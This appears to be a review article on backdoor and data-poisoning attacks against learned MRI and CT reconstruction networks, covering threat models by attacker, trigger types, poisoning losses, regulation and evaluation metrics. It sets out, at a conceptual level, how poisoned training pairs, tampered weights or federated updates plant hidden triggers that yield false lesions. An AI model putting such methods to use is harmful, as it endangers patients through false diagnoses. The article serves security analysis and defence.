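# Backdoor attacks on medical image reconstruction models: threat models and evaluation

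## How learned reconstruction works and what a backdoor in it is

Medical image reconstruction is the computation that turns a scanner's measurements into a picture a doctor can read. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) both depend on it, because neither records a picture directly. For decades the computation consisted of explicit formulas and optimisation routines. Neural networks trained on past scans can now do part or all of it, and they produce usable images from shorter MRI scans and lower-dose CT scans.

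A backdoor attack tampers with such a network before a hospital starts to use it. The tampered network still reconstructs ordinary scans correctly, but when its input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces a false image that the attacker chose in advance. Most research on backdoors is about networks that classify images, and very little of it covers reconstruction. Taneja, Chen and colleagues, in *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?* (2022), described their study as the first to test reconstruction networks against poisoned training data. The clearest formal definitions come from later work on general image denoising and super-resolution (the sharpening of low-resolution pictures), so part of what follows comes from outside medicine.

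### From raw data to an image

One equation covers both scanners:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image, written as a long list of pixel values, y is the raw data, and e is noise. The operator A represents the physics of the scan by mapping an image to the measurements that a noiseless scanner would record. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) calls this the forward model and notes that patient movement or an uneven magnetic field can make the assumed A wrong. Reconstruction means recovering x from y.

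In CT, A adds up the attenuation of X-rays by tissue along straight lines. An X-ray beam enters the body with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I, and −log(I/I₀) equals the total attenuation along its path (Xia, Shan and colleagues, 2022, *Physics-/Model-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography*). The scanner takes this reading at every detector element and from many angles. The readings, arranged by angle and detector position, form the sinogram. If we write A as a matrix, each row corresponds to one ray and contains the weight of each pixel in that ray's total.

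In MRI, A includes a Fourier transform. Magnetic field gradients shape the signal so that each measurement captures one spatial frequency of the image, roughly the strength and position of one pattern of evenly spaced stripes. These measurements form a grid called k-space, which holds broad shapes near its centre and edges and fine detail further out. Scanners also use several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue near it. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, by Çukur, Dar and colleagues, therefore writes A as a chain of three operations: multiply the image by each coil's sensitivity map, take the Fourier transform, and keep only the k-space positions that the scan sampled.

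That last step exists because a full MRI scan takes too long. A scan with acceleration factor R collects one in every R k-space samples. In CT, the concern is radiation. Xia and colleagues put the dose of a single scan at up to 43 millisieverts, about ten times what a person receives from natural background radiation in a year. A clinic can lower the dose by sending fewer photons, which makes the readings noisier, or by measuring from fewer angles (sparse-view CT).

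With too few measurements, the reconstruction equation has more than one solution. Take an image of four pixels, with 5 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. Rays along the rows give sums of 8 and 6, and rays down the columns give 7 and 7. An image with 6 and 2 on top and 1 and 5 below gives the same four sums. Measuring the diagonal from top left to bottom right would distinguish them, because it sums to 9 in the first image and 11 in the second. MRI has the same problem. A single-coil scan of a 320-by-320 image at an acceleration factor of R = 4 has 25,600 measurements for 102,400 unknown pixels.

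The difference between the two small images is what *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) calls an "invisible object", which we can add to any image without changing the data. The set of all such objects is the null space of A. Noise makes the problem worse, because two images whose data differ by less than the noise are also indistinguishable in practice. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) therefore splits every image into a measurement component, which the data determine stably, and a null component, which has to come from prior assumptions about what images look like.

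The null component can matter clinically. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) gives the example of a small tumour whose Fourier transform is close to zero at low frequencies, in a scan that samples mainly low frequencies. The raw data are then almost the same with and without the tumour. If two plausible images lie a distance d apart and produce identical data, any method must return the same reconstruction for both, so its error is at least d/2 for at least one of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cites a general theorem of this form, which holds for every reconstruction method, learned or not.

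So part of every undersampled image comes from somewhere other than the patient's measurements. In a learned method it comes from training.

### Classical methods and three learned families

The oldest methods invert A as if nothing were missing. Filtered back-projection (FBP), the standard formula in CT, filters each projection and smears it back across the image along the lines it came from. The MRI counterpart, zero-filling, puts zeros in the missing k-space positions and applies an inverse Fourier transform. Both are fast and work well on complete data. On incomplete data, zero-filling produces aliasing, in which parts of the anatomy fold over one another. *Physics-informed DeepCT* (2025) describes severe fringe artifacts and blurred detail in FBP images made from such data.

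A later generation of methods searches for an image that fits the data and also looks reasonable. It minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures disagreement with the raw data, and "data consistency" means keeping this term small. The second term, R, is large for implausible images, and λ sets the balance between the two. Compressed sensing, the best-known example in MRI, uses an R that favours images a few wavelet coefficients can describe. Joshi and Krushnasamy, in *Artificial intelligence–powered magnetic resonance imaging reconstruction*, put typical accelerations at about two to four times. The weakness is that experts have to write R by hand, and real anatomy is more complicated than a few coefficients can describe.

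Learned methods replace that handwritten rule with training examples. The simplest ones make a rough first image by FBP or zero-filling and then clean it up with a network. Training uses pairs of undersampled data and good reference images, and adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the references. These methods are easy to build and quick to run. But according to Xia and colleagues, the network cannot easily restore a structure that the first image lost, because it does not have the raw data, and it may treat noise or streaks in the first image as anatomy.

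An unrolled network keeps the raw data in play. Its designer takes an iterative algorithm, fixes the number of steps, and puts a small trained network inside each one. In the version that Heckel and colleagues present, step k computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηₖAᴴ(Axₖ − y) + CNNₖ(xₖ)

The middle term projects the current image through A and compares the result with the real measurements. It then maps the difference back into the image with Aᴴ, the conjugate transpose of A, and scales it by the step size ηₖ. The last term is a convolutional network that removes noise and artifacts. *Benchmarking Learned Algorithms for Computed Tomography Image Reconstruction Tasks* (Kiss, Biguri and colleagues, 2024) notes that this kind of reconstruction network is given the physics instead of learning it, but that adding trained parts to the algorithm removes its mathematical guarantees. The middle term is also limited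 in how far it can restrain a backdoor, because a change in the null component does not alter Axₖ and so goes uncorrected.

Diffusion models are trained only on good images. Training adds noise to the images in stages, and a network learns what scans look like in general by learning to remove it. To reconstruct a particular patient's image, the procedure starts from pure noise and alternates a denoising step with a correction towards the raw data. The network acts as the prior, filling the role of R in compressed sensing. Because A is used only during reconstruction, one trained model can serve many sampling patterns. But reconstruction is slow. In the sparse-view CT experiments of *Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators for Multi-Rate Sparse-View CT* (2025), the diffusion baseline used a 1,000-step noise schedule, while the unrolled baseline had three stages.

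Learned reconstruction can improve image quality, but it can also add false features or erase real ones. Çukur and colleagues reconstructed one brain scan with several methods and found lower error with the learned ones. The network trained on reference images suppressed artifacts best, but it also introduced a few subtle synthetic features. Such hallucinations can occur without an attacker. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces a case in which a learned reconstruction erased the evidence of a torn meniscus, a cartilage pad in the knee.

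### The two requirements of a backdoor

Call the reconstruction network F, the trigger t and the attacker's target output z. A working backdoor has to meet two conditions at once:

F(y) ≈ x for clean raw data

F(y + t) ≈ z for raw data that carry the trigger

*I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the same two goals for image-to-image networks in general, calling them normal-functionality and effectiveness. The attack needs normal-functionality because a hospital would notice a bad product and stop using it. The plus sign is shorthand, since a trigger need not be a pattern added to the data. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (Wan, Cheng and Shen, 2025) puts the trigger in the communication channel that carries the image.

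Both conditions fit into one training loss. Let L_clean be the average squared difference between F(y) and x over the clean examples, and L_backdoor the average squared difference between F(y + t) and z over the poisoned ones. Then the attacker wants the network to minimise

L = a·L_clean + b·L_backdoor

where a and b set how much each goal counts. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BadSR*, use this weighted form for super-resolution; Jiang and colleagues start from a plain sum.

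An attacker who runs the training can choose the weights a and b. An attacker who can only insert altered examples into someone else's dataset needs no malicious code, and influences the weights through the fraction p of training pairs that are poisoned. If the victim averages the ordinary reconstruction error over all pairs, the average is exactly (1 − p)·L_clean + p·L_backdoor.

The two goals conflict because y and y + t are nearly identical inputs, yet the network must reconstruct different images from them. Jiang and colleagues report that when they simply added the two losses, the larger one tended to dominate training and the attack became less effective, so they added methods that rebalance the two tasks during training.

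How hard this is depends a good deal on z. Jiang and colleagues used a single picture of a bug, unrelated to the input, as the target for every triggered image. This demonstrates the attack clearly, but a radiologist would reject the result at a glance. A dangerous medical target would be the patient's own scan with one small change, so z would differ from patient to patient and equal x almost everywhere. Such an attack is harder to measure, because even a model with no backdoor would score a low L_backdoor when most of the pixels match.

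The recipe also fits some reconstruction families better than others, because it corrupts pairs of input and reference images. Clean-up and unrolled networks usually train on such pairs, but a diffusion prior trains on images alone. When Jiang and colleagues set diffusion models aside, they note that existing backdoors in those models manipulate the diffusion process itself and do not carry over to image-to-image networks.

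### What changes when the output is an image

A backdoor is easier to picture in a classifier than in a reconstruction model. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that reads chest X-rays and outputs disease labels, using a patch of three by three pixels as the trigger. The attack reached an AUROC (a score on which 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance) of up to 1.00 on triggered images, while the network still scored up to 0.85 on clean ones. To poison a training example, the attacker adds the patch and changes the label. The network then only has to learn to associate the patch with a class, which it can do without using the rest of the image.

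A backdoored reconstruction network must produce every pixel of a convincing false image, whereas a backdoored classifier only has to output the wrong class. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone reporting an attack success rate must first decide how close to z the output has to be. Methods built for classifiers also do not transfer well. *FIBA* (2021), itself an attack on medical image analysis, noted that earlier backdoors were all designed for classification and that it was unknown whether they would work on tasks with dense outputs, such as segmentation. Taneja and colleagues then found that simple trigger-based attacks performed poorly on reconstruction networks. They did significantly better by generating the attack with bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that triggers from the classification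 literature struck a poor balance between clean performance and attack strength. Two independent groups reporting the same difficulty is decent evidence that it is real, although neither result means that a simple trigger can never work.

The poisoned "label" is also harder to hide in reconstruction than in classification, because it is a full reference image rather than one word in a table. If that image shows a bug where a knee should be, whoever cleans the data will throw it out. Attackers on classifiers can avoid mislabelled examples by using a clean-label attack, which leaves every label correct and alters only the input images. Guo and colleagues explain that this attack does not apply to super-resolution because it relies on a class whose features the input can imitate, and super-resolution has no classes. They instead alter the reference image slightly, within a fixed limit, so that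 its internal features in a second network move towards those of the target.

Medical data pose a further obstacle to attackers that photographs do not, because the reference image in a training pair often comes from the same scan as the input. In sparse-view CT, for example, *CG-GLORE* (2026) uses the full set of projections for the reference and a subset of them for the input. A hospital that keeps the full raw data could recompute every reference and find the ones that do not match. An attacker would have to alter the full raw data too, or attack after the references have been made.

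### Three attacks on one knee

Suppose an MRI scanner collects a quarter of k-space from a patient with a healthy knee. A reconstruction network makes the image, and a classifier checks it for meniscal tears before a radiologist looks at it. An attacker could cause a false diagnosis of a torn meniscus in three different ways.

An attacker may have planted a backdoor in the reconstruction network by poisoning its training months earlier. When a patient's k-space data carry the trigger, the network adds a tear that is not there to the image. Both the radiologist and any software that reads the scan then work from this false image. The network reconstructs the next patient's image correctly because those data carry no trigger.

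The backdoor may instead sit in the classifier, with only the trigger in the raw data. Yang, Chen and colleagues built this attack for CT in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*. They added a trigger to the sinogram, reconstructed the image with ordinary FBP, and trained the backdoor into a downstream model that diagnoses COVID-19. Their stated aim was to keep the reconstructed image looking normal. In the knee example, the radiologist would see an intact meniscus while the classifier reports a tear. The reconstruction step works correctly and only carries the trigger into the image, though the attack is easy to mistake for one on reconstruction because it starts in raw data.

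In the remaining case, nobody has tampered with any model. The attacker computes a small change to this patient's k-space data that makes the clean network produce an image showing the tear. Buğday and colleagues did something close to this with networks trained on fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans. Their method searches for a change that produces a chosen detail inside a marked region and leaves the rest of the reconstruction as it was. They inserted short white lines and suggested a false meniscal tear on a healthy knee as a possible next step. The attacker needs the patient's data and access to the network to compute such a change, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be prepared before the patient arrives.

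An investigator could tell the cases apart by looking at the image, then rerunning the same raw data with one model at a time replaced by a clean one.

| What the attacker did | Tear visible in the image? | With a clean reconstruction network | With a clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the reconstruction network | Yes | The tear disappears | The tear remains |
| Trigger in raw data, backdoor in the classifier | No | The false diagnosis normally remains | The false diagnosis disappears |
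| Test-time perturbation | Yes | The tear remains, since the network was clean already | The tear remains |

Real attacks can fall between these categories. Jiang and colleagues also backdoored a denoising network so that its output looked normal but carried a faint pattern that made an unmodified classifier fail. This counts as a backdoor in the denoising network because that is the model they tampered with, even though the attack targets the classifier and a radiologist might notice nothing. A harder problem is that their trigger may have some effect on a clean model too, because they computed it as a perturbation that pushes the network's output towards the target image before they trained the backdoor in. Researchers therefore have to test such a trigger on a clean model before attributing its whole effect to the backdoor.

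## Who could plant and trigger a backdoor

A backdoor in a reconstruction network has no effect until a scan contains the trigger. An attacker therefore needs access to the training data or the model, and later to a patient's scan. Few people have both kinds of access. An engineer at a software company might be able to tamper with a network but never touch a hospital's scanner, while a radiology technician might operate the scanner but have no way to change the network.

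Surveys mostly classify attackers by how they plant the backdoor. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) separates attackers who can only modify training data from those who control the whole training process. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds tampering with a model's weights, the numbers it learns. It also lists applying a trigger to an input as a way to inject a backdoor, although a trigger has no backdoor to activate unless someone has already tampered with the model.

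A threat model that covers only planting or only triggering a backdoor omits some of the access the attacker needs. Yang and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker can access a CT scanner or its data link, and they call this a weaker assumption than access to the diagnostic model. But their method also trains that model on poisoned data, so the attacker must be able to influence its training too.

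### Planting the backdoor

The attacker with the least access can only alter training data. They change some scans in a shared dataset and wait for a developer to use it. They need to know the task and the data format, but not the victim's network. Guo and colleagues, for example, assumed no knowledge of its architecture or weights and prepared their poisoned images on a substitute network. This attacker does not control who downloads the data or how training proceeds. The poisoned scans must also survive data cleaning and, where the full raw data exist, recomputation of the references.

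Raw k-space data are scarce, so a common practice in MRI research is to calculate artificial k-space from processed images published for another purpose, such as segmentation. Heckel and colleagues call this "off-label" use and warn that it makes results look better than they are. It also leaves the developer with no original measurements to check the images against. However, it restricts the attacker. Because the developer derives each input from its reference image, the attacker cannot pair an input with a reference that contradicts it, and can only teach the network an association. For example, if every poisoned image contains both a small mark and a false lesion, the network might learn to add the lesion when the mark is present and the undersampled data do not determine whether a lesion is there. This possibility follows from how such datasets are made, but it still needs to be tested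 experimentally.

A supplier who trains and distributes the network has far more control, because they choose the data, the loss and the architecture. Jiang and colleagues assumed such an attacker, who did not need to know which classifier would later be applied to the images. A hospital that tests the product on its own scans, which is the obvious check, will not detect a well-designed backdoor, because it is built to change the output only when the trigger is present.

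*BAPLe++* (2026) describes an even lighter form of this attack on medical foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that hospitals adapt to particular tasks. The attacker supplies a poisoned "prompt", a small learned input that adapts the model without changing the model itself. The attacker can offer this prompt as a paid service or through a public repository such as Hugging Face.

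Retraining a purchased model on local data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, retrained a backdoored traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Classifying traffic signs is very different from reconstructing MRI images, but the result gives hospitals a reason not to rely on local fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

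In federated training, several hospitals train one network without pooling their scans. Each trains a copy on its own patients' scans and sends its weight changes to a server, which combines them. A malicious hospital therefore sees the shared model at every round, but not the other hospitals' data. Simple averaging offers little protection against such a hospital. If five hospitals propose changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42 to the same weight, the last one raises the mean to 10, while the median is 2.

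*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* tested median aggregation against a participant who added noise to its training data. *Secure yet fragile* found that triggered attacks almost always succeeded against some medical classifiers under plain averaging. Median aggregation is weaker against an attacker who keeps each change close to the other participants' changes. Encryption that hides each hospital's update from the server protects privacy but makes it harder for the server to detect an unusual update.

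The remaining possible attacker is an insider who replaces or edits the weights of a finished network. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this for an employee of a company that uses neural networks, and for someone who takes a published model, adds a backdoor and hosts it again. The attacker needs the model file and an understanding of its structure, but no training data, so cleaning the dataset does not prevent the attack. A digital signature on the file lets the scanner reject weights that changed after the manufacturer signed them, but it gives no protection if the insider acts before signing.

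### Supplying the trigger

Altering the raw data inside the scanner is the most direct way to trigger a backdoor. The attacker needs write access to the scanner's computer and must know the data format and the trigger pattern. They can then choose the patient and the moment. Yang and colleagues used a public CT dataset to test the effect of such a change, but their test does not show how difficult it would be to insert the trigger in a scanner.

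An attacker could also change the data in transit between the scanner hardware that records the signal and the computer that reconstructs the image. This may be a short internal link in an ordinary clinical scanner, but research hospitals often have longer routes. Heckel and colleagues list open-source tools for working with raw MRI data, including Yarra, which automates its collection. Encrypting and authenticating the data would block this attack. There seems to be no published test of the attack on a live scanner connection.

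A trigger can also be a condition of the scan, so nobody has to edit any data. The closest experiments come from outside medicine. Wan and colleagues trained a wireless image system to output a false picture when the signal-to-noise ratio was −15 decibels and the correct one when it was 15 decibels. In another version, the trigger was a particular type of signal fading. In *Capacity Overflow* (2026), the trigger for an image network is the number of images a server processes together. Both attacks use conditions that can arise in normal operation.

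The MRI equivalent could be a sampling pattern or a coil setting. Some developers give the reconstruction network the sampling mask, a record of which k-space positions the scanner measured, to help it handle different patterns. A backdoor in such a network could use the mask as its trigger. Heckel and colleagues note that networks can perform poorly on sampling schemes absent from their training data, so staff might also overlook the errors the backdoor causes.

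An object in the field of view, such as a marker taped to the skin, would work differently because the scanner measures it along with the patient, so data consistency preserves it as part of the image. For MRI and CT reconstruction, all of these acquisition triggers remain proposals.

Finally, the trigger might occur by chance. Suppose an attacker trains the network to react to an implant that one patient in 1,000 has. A hospital that performs 20,000 scans a year would produce about 20 false images without anyone tampering with the scanner. However, the attacker cannot choose the victims, and testers may encounter the trigger by accident. A random test set of 500 scans has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one such patient, and a set of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Testers would still have to notice that the image was wrong. Chance triggers have not been tested in reconstruction.

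### What the attacker might want

A backdoor that removes a lesion from a scan could delay the patient's treatment. An investigator who found one missing lesion would have little reason to suspect sabotage, because reconstruction networks can make the same error without being attacked. According to Heckel and colleagues, the organisers of the second fastMRI challenge, a public competition in MRI reconstruction, found that leading networks sometimes turned abnormal structures into normal-looking ones, and that SSIM scores did not reflect the error.

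An invented lesion could lead to a needless biopsy or operation, or support a fraudulent insurance claim. Buğday and colleagues showed that test-time perturbations can make clean networks output false details, but they did not show how reliably a backdoor could do the same.

Some attackers may only want to make images worse. Jiang and colleagues note that their backdoor could add noise or lower the resolution, and they consider it harder to produce a chosen false image. In a hospital, poor images would cause delays and repeat scans. They would also draw attention quickly, so this aim suits sabotage better than a long campaign.

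Checking image quality is not enough to catch a false result from a downstream model. Heckel and colleagues report that reconstruction quality correlated only weakly with segmentation quality in the 2022 K2S challenge, which combined the two tasks on knee MRI. One of the best segmentation models produced reconstructions full of artifacts. This suggests that a good image is weak evidence that a downstream model's result will be correct.

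### The closed-scanner objection

Heckel and colleagues write that adversarial attacks are generally not a major concern for clinical MRI because clinical systems are typically closed and require password access. Researchers have nonetheless found such attacks useful for studying how robust a network is.

For most criminals, a reconstruction backdoor would take more work than other ways of achieving the same goal. Someone who can rewrite raw data inside a scanner has already got past its security, and could then replace the finished image, delete the scan or lock the machine for ransom, none of which requires machine learning. A manufacturer may also train its networks on private scans that outsiders cannot edit.

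But the objection applies to changes made at the time of the scan. A password on the scanner does not help if the manufacturer installed a network that already contained a backdoor. Ordinary software has been compromised this way. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with a vendor's build process, and the vendor then distributed the compromised software to thousands of organisations. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), cite the attack as a precedent for attacks on medical AI suppliers.

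An attacker could also plant a backdoor through shared data. Heckel and colleagues credit a few public collections of raw k-space data, including fastMRI and SKM-TEA, with speeding up the whole field. A poisoned copy of one of these could reach many research groups. This possibility is not evidence that anyone has poisoned the collections or that manufacturers train commercial products on them.

Attackers can also get into hospital networks. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues described a penetration test that they carried out with a hospital's permission. A tester entered the radiology department and attached a small device that intercepted CT scans. The attack required physical entry to the building, but it still undermines the assumption that a hospital's internal network is safe. It also supports the point that attackers have easier targets than a reconstruction network, because the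 team worked with finished images rather than raw data.

The objection therefore applies strongly to an intruder who must edit each patient's raw data, but much less to a supplier or to a trigger that arises during normal scanning. However, the triggers that best avoid the objection remain untested in medical reconstruction.

There appears to be no public record of a real backdoor in a reconstruction network that a hospital was using. The absence of reports is mildly reassuring at best, because few hospitals could have detected a backdoor. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) describes a shortage of detection tools that healthcare security teams can install.

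### The 2026 health-care scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describe eight ways someone might poison medical AI. In three, an insider corrupts a pneumonia detector, a clinical language model or an operating-room scheduler. In a fourth, one hospital poisons a federated pathology model, and in a fifth, someone uses hundreds of fake patients to plant false histories in medical records. The rest target organ allocation, crisis triage and a supplier of foundation models. They state that none of these is a documented incident, and they rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three.

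In the pneumonia scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the detector then misses the disease in patients from a particular demographic group. The attackers in this analysis can alter data they handle at work but cannot touch the deployed system. A demographic trigger suits them because patients from the targeted group will arrive without the attacker's involvement. The article cites *BadNets* for its estimates of success on medical images, but that evidence does not match the scenario because the *BadNets* researchers deliberately added triggers to pictures.

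Abtahi and colleagues argue that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. They reason that a network trained on 250 poisoned examples for three to five passes through the data is exposed to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean examples the dataset contains. If they are right, a bigger dataset offers no protection by itself.

The article lacks evidence for reconstruction, since none of the 53 works in its main reference list studies a reconstruction model. The work it cites for the claim that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the dataset size, concerns large language models, and *BadNets* used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The article is also not quite consistent, because it says that small medical datasets increase the danger, but dataset size would make no difference if only the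 number of poisoned examples mattered.

Reconstruction could behave differently because of its training loss. The poisoning rate p is also the backdoor's weight in the average training error, so 250 poisoned examples count for a hundredth as much in a dataset of a million (p = 0.025%) as in one of 10,000 (p = 2.5%). That may not matter if the network can learn both tasks almost perfectly, because both losses can then approach zero. If the tasks compete, as Jiang and colleagues found in image-to-image networks, training will favour the clean one. An experimenter would have to vary the number of poisoned scans and the size of the dataset separately to settle the question.

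### What US and EU rules require

The main binding rule in the United States is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It covers "cyber devices", a legal category of connected medical products. Manufacturers must demonstrate reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. They must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy.

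A list of components can help a hospital check whether its scanner contains a compromised software library, but the list does not have to record which scans were used to train the reconstruction network or who supplied them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, gives more detailed advice in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, final but nonbinding guidance issued in February 2026. A separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with AI directly and lists data poisoning as a threat, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published the AI guidance as a draft in January 2025, and Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in October 2026.

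Reviewers may ask manufacturers for more than the documents require. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in questions about matters such as data poisoning and data control. Some concern products with only a USB port and no internet connection, so the FDA does not seem to accept isolation as a complete answer.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security and specify protection against unauthorised access. Abtahi and colleagues say that neither this regulation nor the AI Act has specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. That is fair if they mean a prescribed test, but Article 15 of the AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components.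 Article 10 covers the origin of training data. Neither article specifies how to test a reconstruction network for a hidden trigger. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, although the duties in these articles do not apply yet.

### Comparing the attackers

The ratings in the plausibility column below are judgements based on the access each attacker needs and the available experiments. There are no incident figures to calculate probabilities from.

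| Attacker | Access to plant and trigger | Knowledge needed | Likely aim | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a shared dataset | Can alter training scans; needs an accomplice, an acquisition condition or chance to trigger the backdoor | Task and data format; a substitute network can stand in for the victim's | Removed or invented lesions in patients the attacker cannot choose | Moderate for research models, low for commercial scanners |
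| Malicious supplier, or an intruder at an honest one | Controls training or distribution; may also be able to supply triggers through software updates | Full knowledge of the network, but not necessarily of the downstream model | Any of the four aims | Low for an established manufacturer, higher for a model from a public repository; one success could affect many hospitals |
| Hospital in federated training | Can alter its own data and updates; can trigger the backdoor on its own scanners, but not easily elsewhere | The shared model and its own data | General degradation, or false results at other hospitals through a common trigger | Moderate where the server uses plain averaging; triggered attacks on reconstruction are untested |
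| Insider who replaces weights | Can write to the model file; may also have access to scanners | The network's structure, but no training data | A false image or downstream result for a chosen patient | Low where the scanner checks signatures, moderate where it does not |
| Intruder in a scanner or on its data link | Can add a trigger to raw data; needs someone else to have planted the backdoor | The data format and the exact trigger | A false result for a chosen patient | Low, because the same access allows simpler attacks |

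## How attack success, image quality and concealment are measured

Most published scores for an attack on an image network compare two images, and readers need to know which two to interpret a score. For example, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a standard measure of similarity between images, and a higher value means a closer match. A PSNR of 42 decibels could mean that the trigger barely changes the input, or that the false output closely matches the one the attacker intended.

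### Four comparisons

As before, F is the backdoored network, y the clean raw data, t the trigger, x the true image and z the target output. In practice, a high-quality reference image stands in for x.

| Quantity | Image under test | Compared with | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean performance | F(y), the output for clean raw data | The reference image x | A close match |
| Attack effect | F(y + t), the output for triggered raw data | The target output z | A close match |
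| Visibility of the trigger | y + t, or a simple image made from it | y, or the same kind of image made from y | A close match |
| Visibility of tampering in the output | F(y + t) | F(y) | A close match everywhere except the intended change |

A successful attack is much harder to conceal when the target image z is an unrelated picture, such as one of a bug, than when it is the patient's own scan with one lesion removed.

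Jiang and colleagues measured most of these quantities separately. They used SSIM, another similarity score, for clean performance and attack effect, and LPIPS for the visibility of the trigger. But they also added the two SSIM values together to find the trigger with the best balance. This sum can be misleading because a network that scores 0.90 on both has the same total as one that scores 0.80 on clean inputs and 1.00 on triggered ones. A hospital would be more likely to notice a problem with the second network.

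Yang and colleagues report PSNR and SSIM for images reconstructed from triggered CT data, but they do not say which reference images they used. They leave these scores blank for the clean baseline, which suggests that they compared each triggered image with its own untriggered version, since an image has no finite PSNR against itself. If so, their PSNR of 42 decibels measures how visible the trigger is after reconstruction. If they used ground-truth images instead, it would also include the ordinary errors of filtered back-projection.

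### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE). For two images u and v with N pixels each,

MSE(u, v) = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

PSNR(u, v) = 10 log₁₀(P² / MSE(u, v))

where P is the peak value. Every 10 decibels (dB) corresponds to a tenfold fall in the mean squared error.

PSNR depends on the choice of peak value P. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (Marchetto, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2024) uses the maximum of the reference image. Under that rule, one very bright blood vessel that raises P from 1 to 2 adds 6 dB to the score even if the errors stay the same.

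The effect is much larger for a trigger in k-space. For a fully sampled 320-by-320 image with a peak of 1 and an average brightness of 0.25, the value at the centre of k-space is 80 if the Fourier transform preserves total energy. An added pattern then has the same mean squared error in k-space as in the image, but its PSNR is 38 dB higher in k-space because the peak value P is 80 instead of 1. A trigger with a mediocre PSNR of 30 dB in the image would therefore have a PSNR of 68 dB in the raw data.

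Buğday and colleagues avoided this problem by zero-filling both the original and the altered k-space data and comparing the resulting images. The opposite problem can arise in CT, where Yang and colleagues found that triggers from earlier attacks barely changed how the sinogram looked but left noise and artifacts in the reconstructed image. A study should report the trigger's visibility in both, since software may check the raw data while a radiologist sees only the image.

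SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure inside small windows. For one window,

SSIM(u, v) = [(2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂)] / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)]

Here μᵤ and μᵥ are the two windows' average brightnesses, σᵤ² and σᵥ² are their variances, and σᵤᵥ is their covariance, which is high when the windows brighten and darken in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

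*Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that an SSIM above 0.9 is excellent and one below 0.8 may indicate visible loss of structure. This rule does little to help find a small false lesion, because SSIM is averaged over windows across the image, and a window over the lesion has no more weight than one over healthy tissue or empty air. SSIM also depends on the reference being the better image. In a cardiac MRI challenge that *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) summarises, radiologists rated some reconstructions above the reference images, and SSIM fell as the reconstructions improved on the reference.

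LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what a pretrained network computes from the two images. Both images pass through a network such as VGG, which learned to classify photographs, and each layer l produces a grid of features, f_l. LPIPS adds up the weighted squared differences:

LPIPS(u, v) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖aₗ ⊙ (f_l(u) − f_l(v))‖²

The inner sum runs over all positions (h, 𝓌) in a grid of height Hₗ and width Wₗ. The weights aₗ determine how much each feature channel contributes, and ⊙ denotes channel-by-channel multiplication. Identical images score 0, and lower scores mean the images are more similar.

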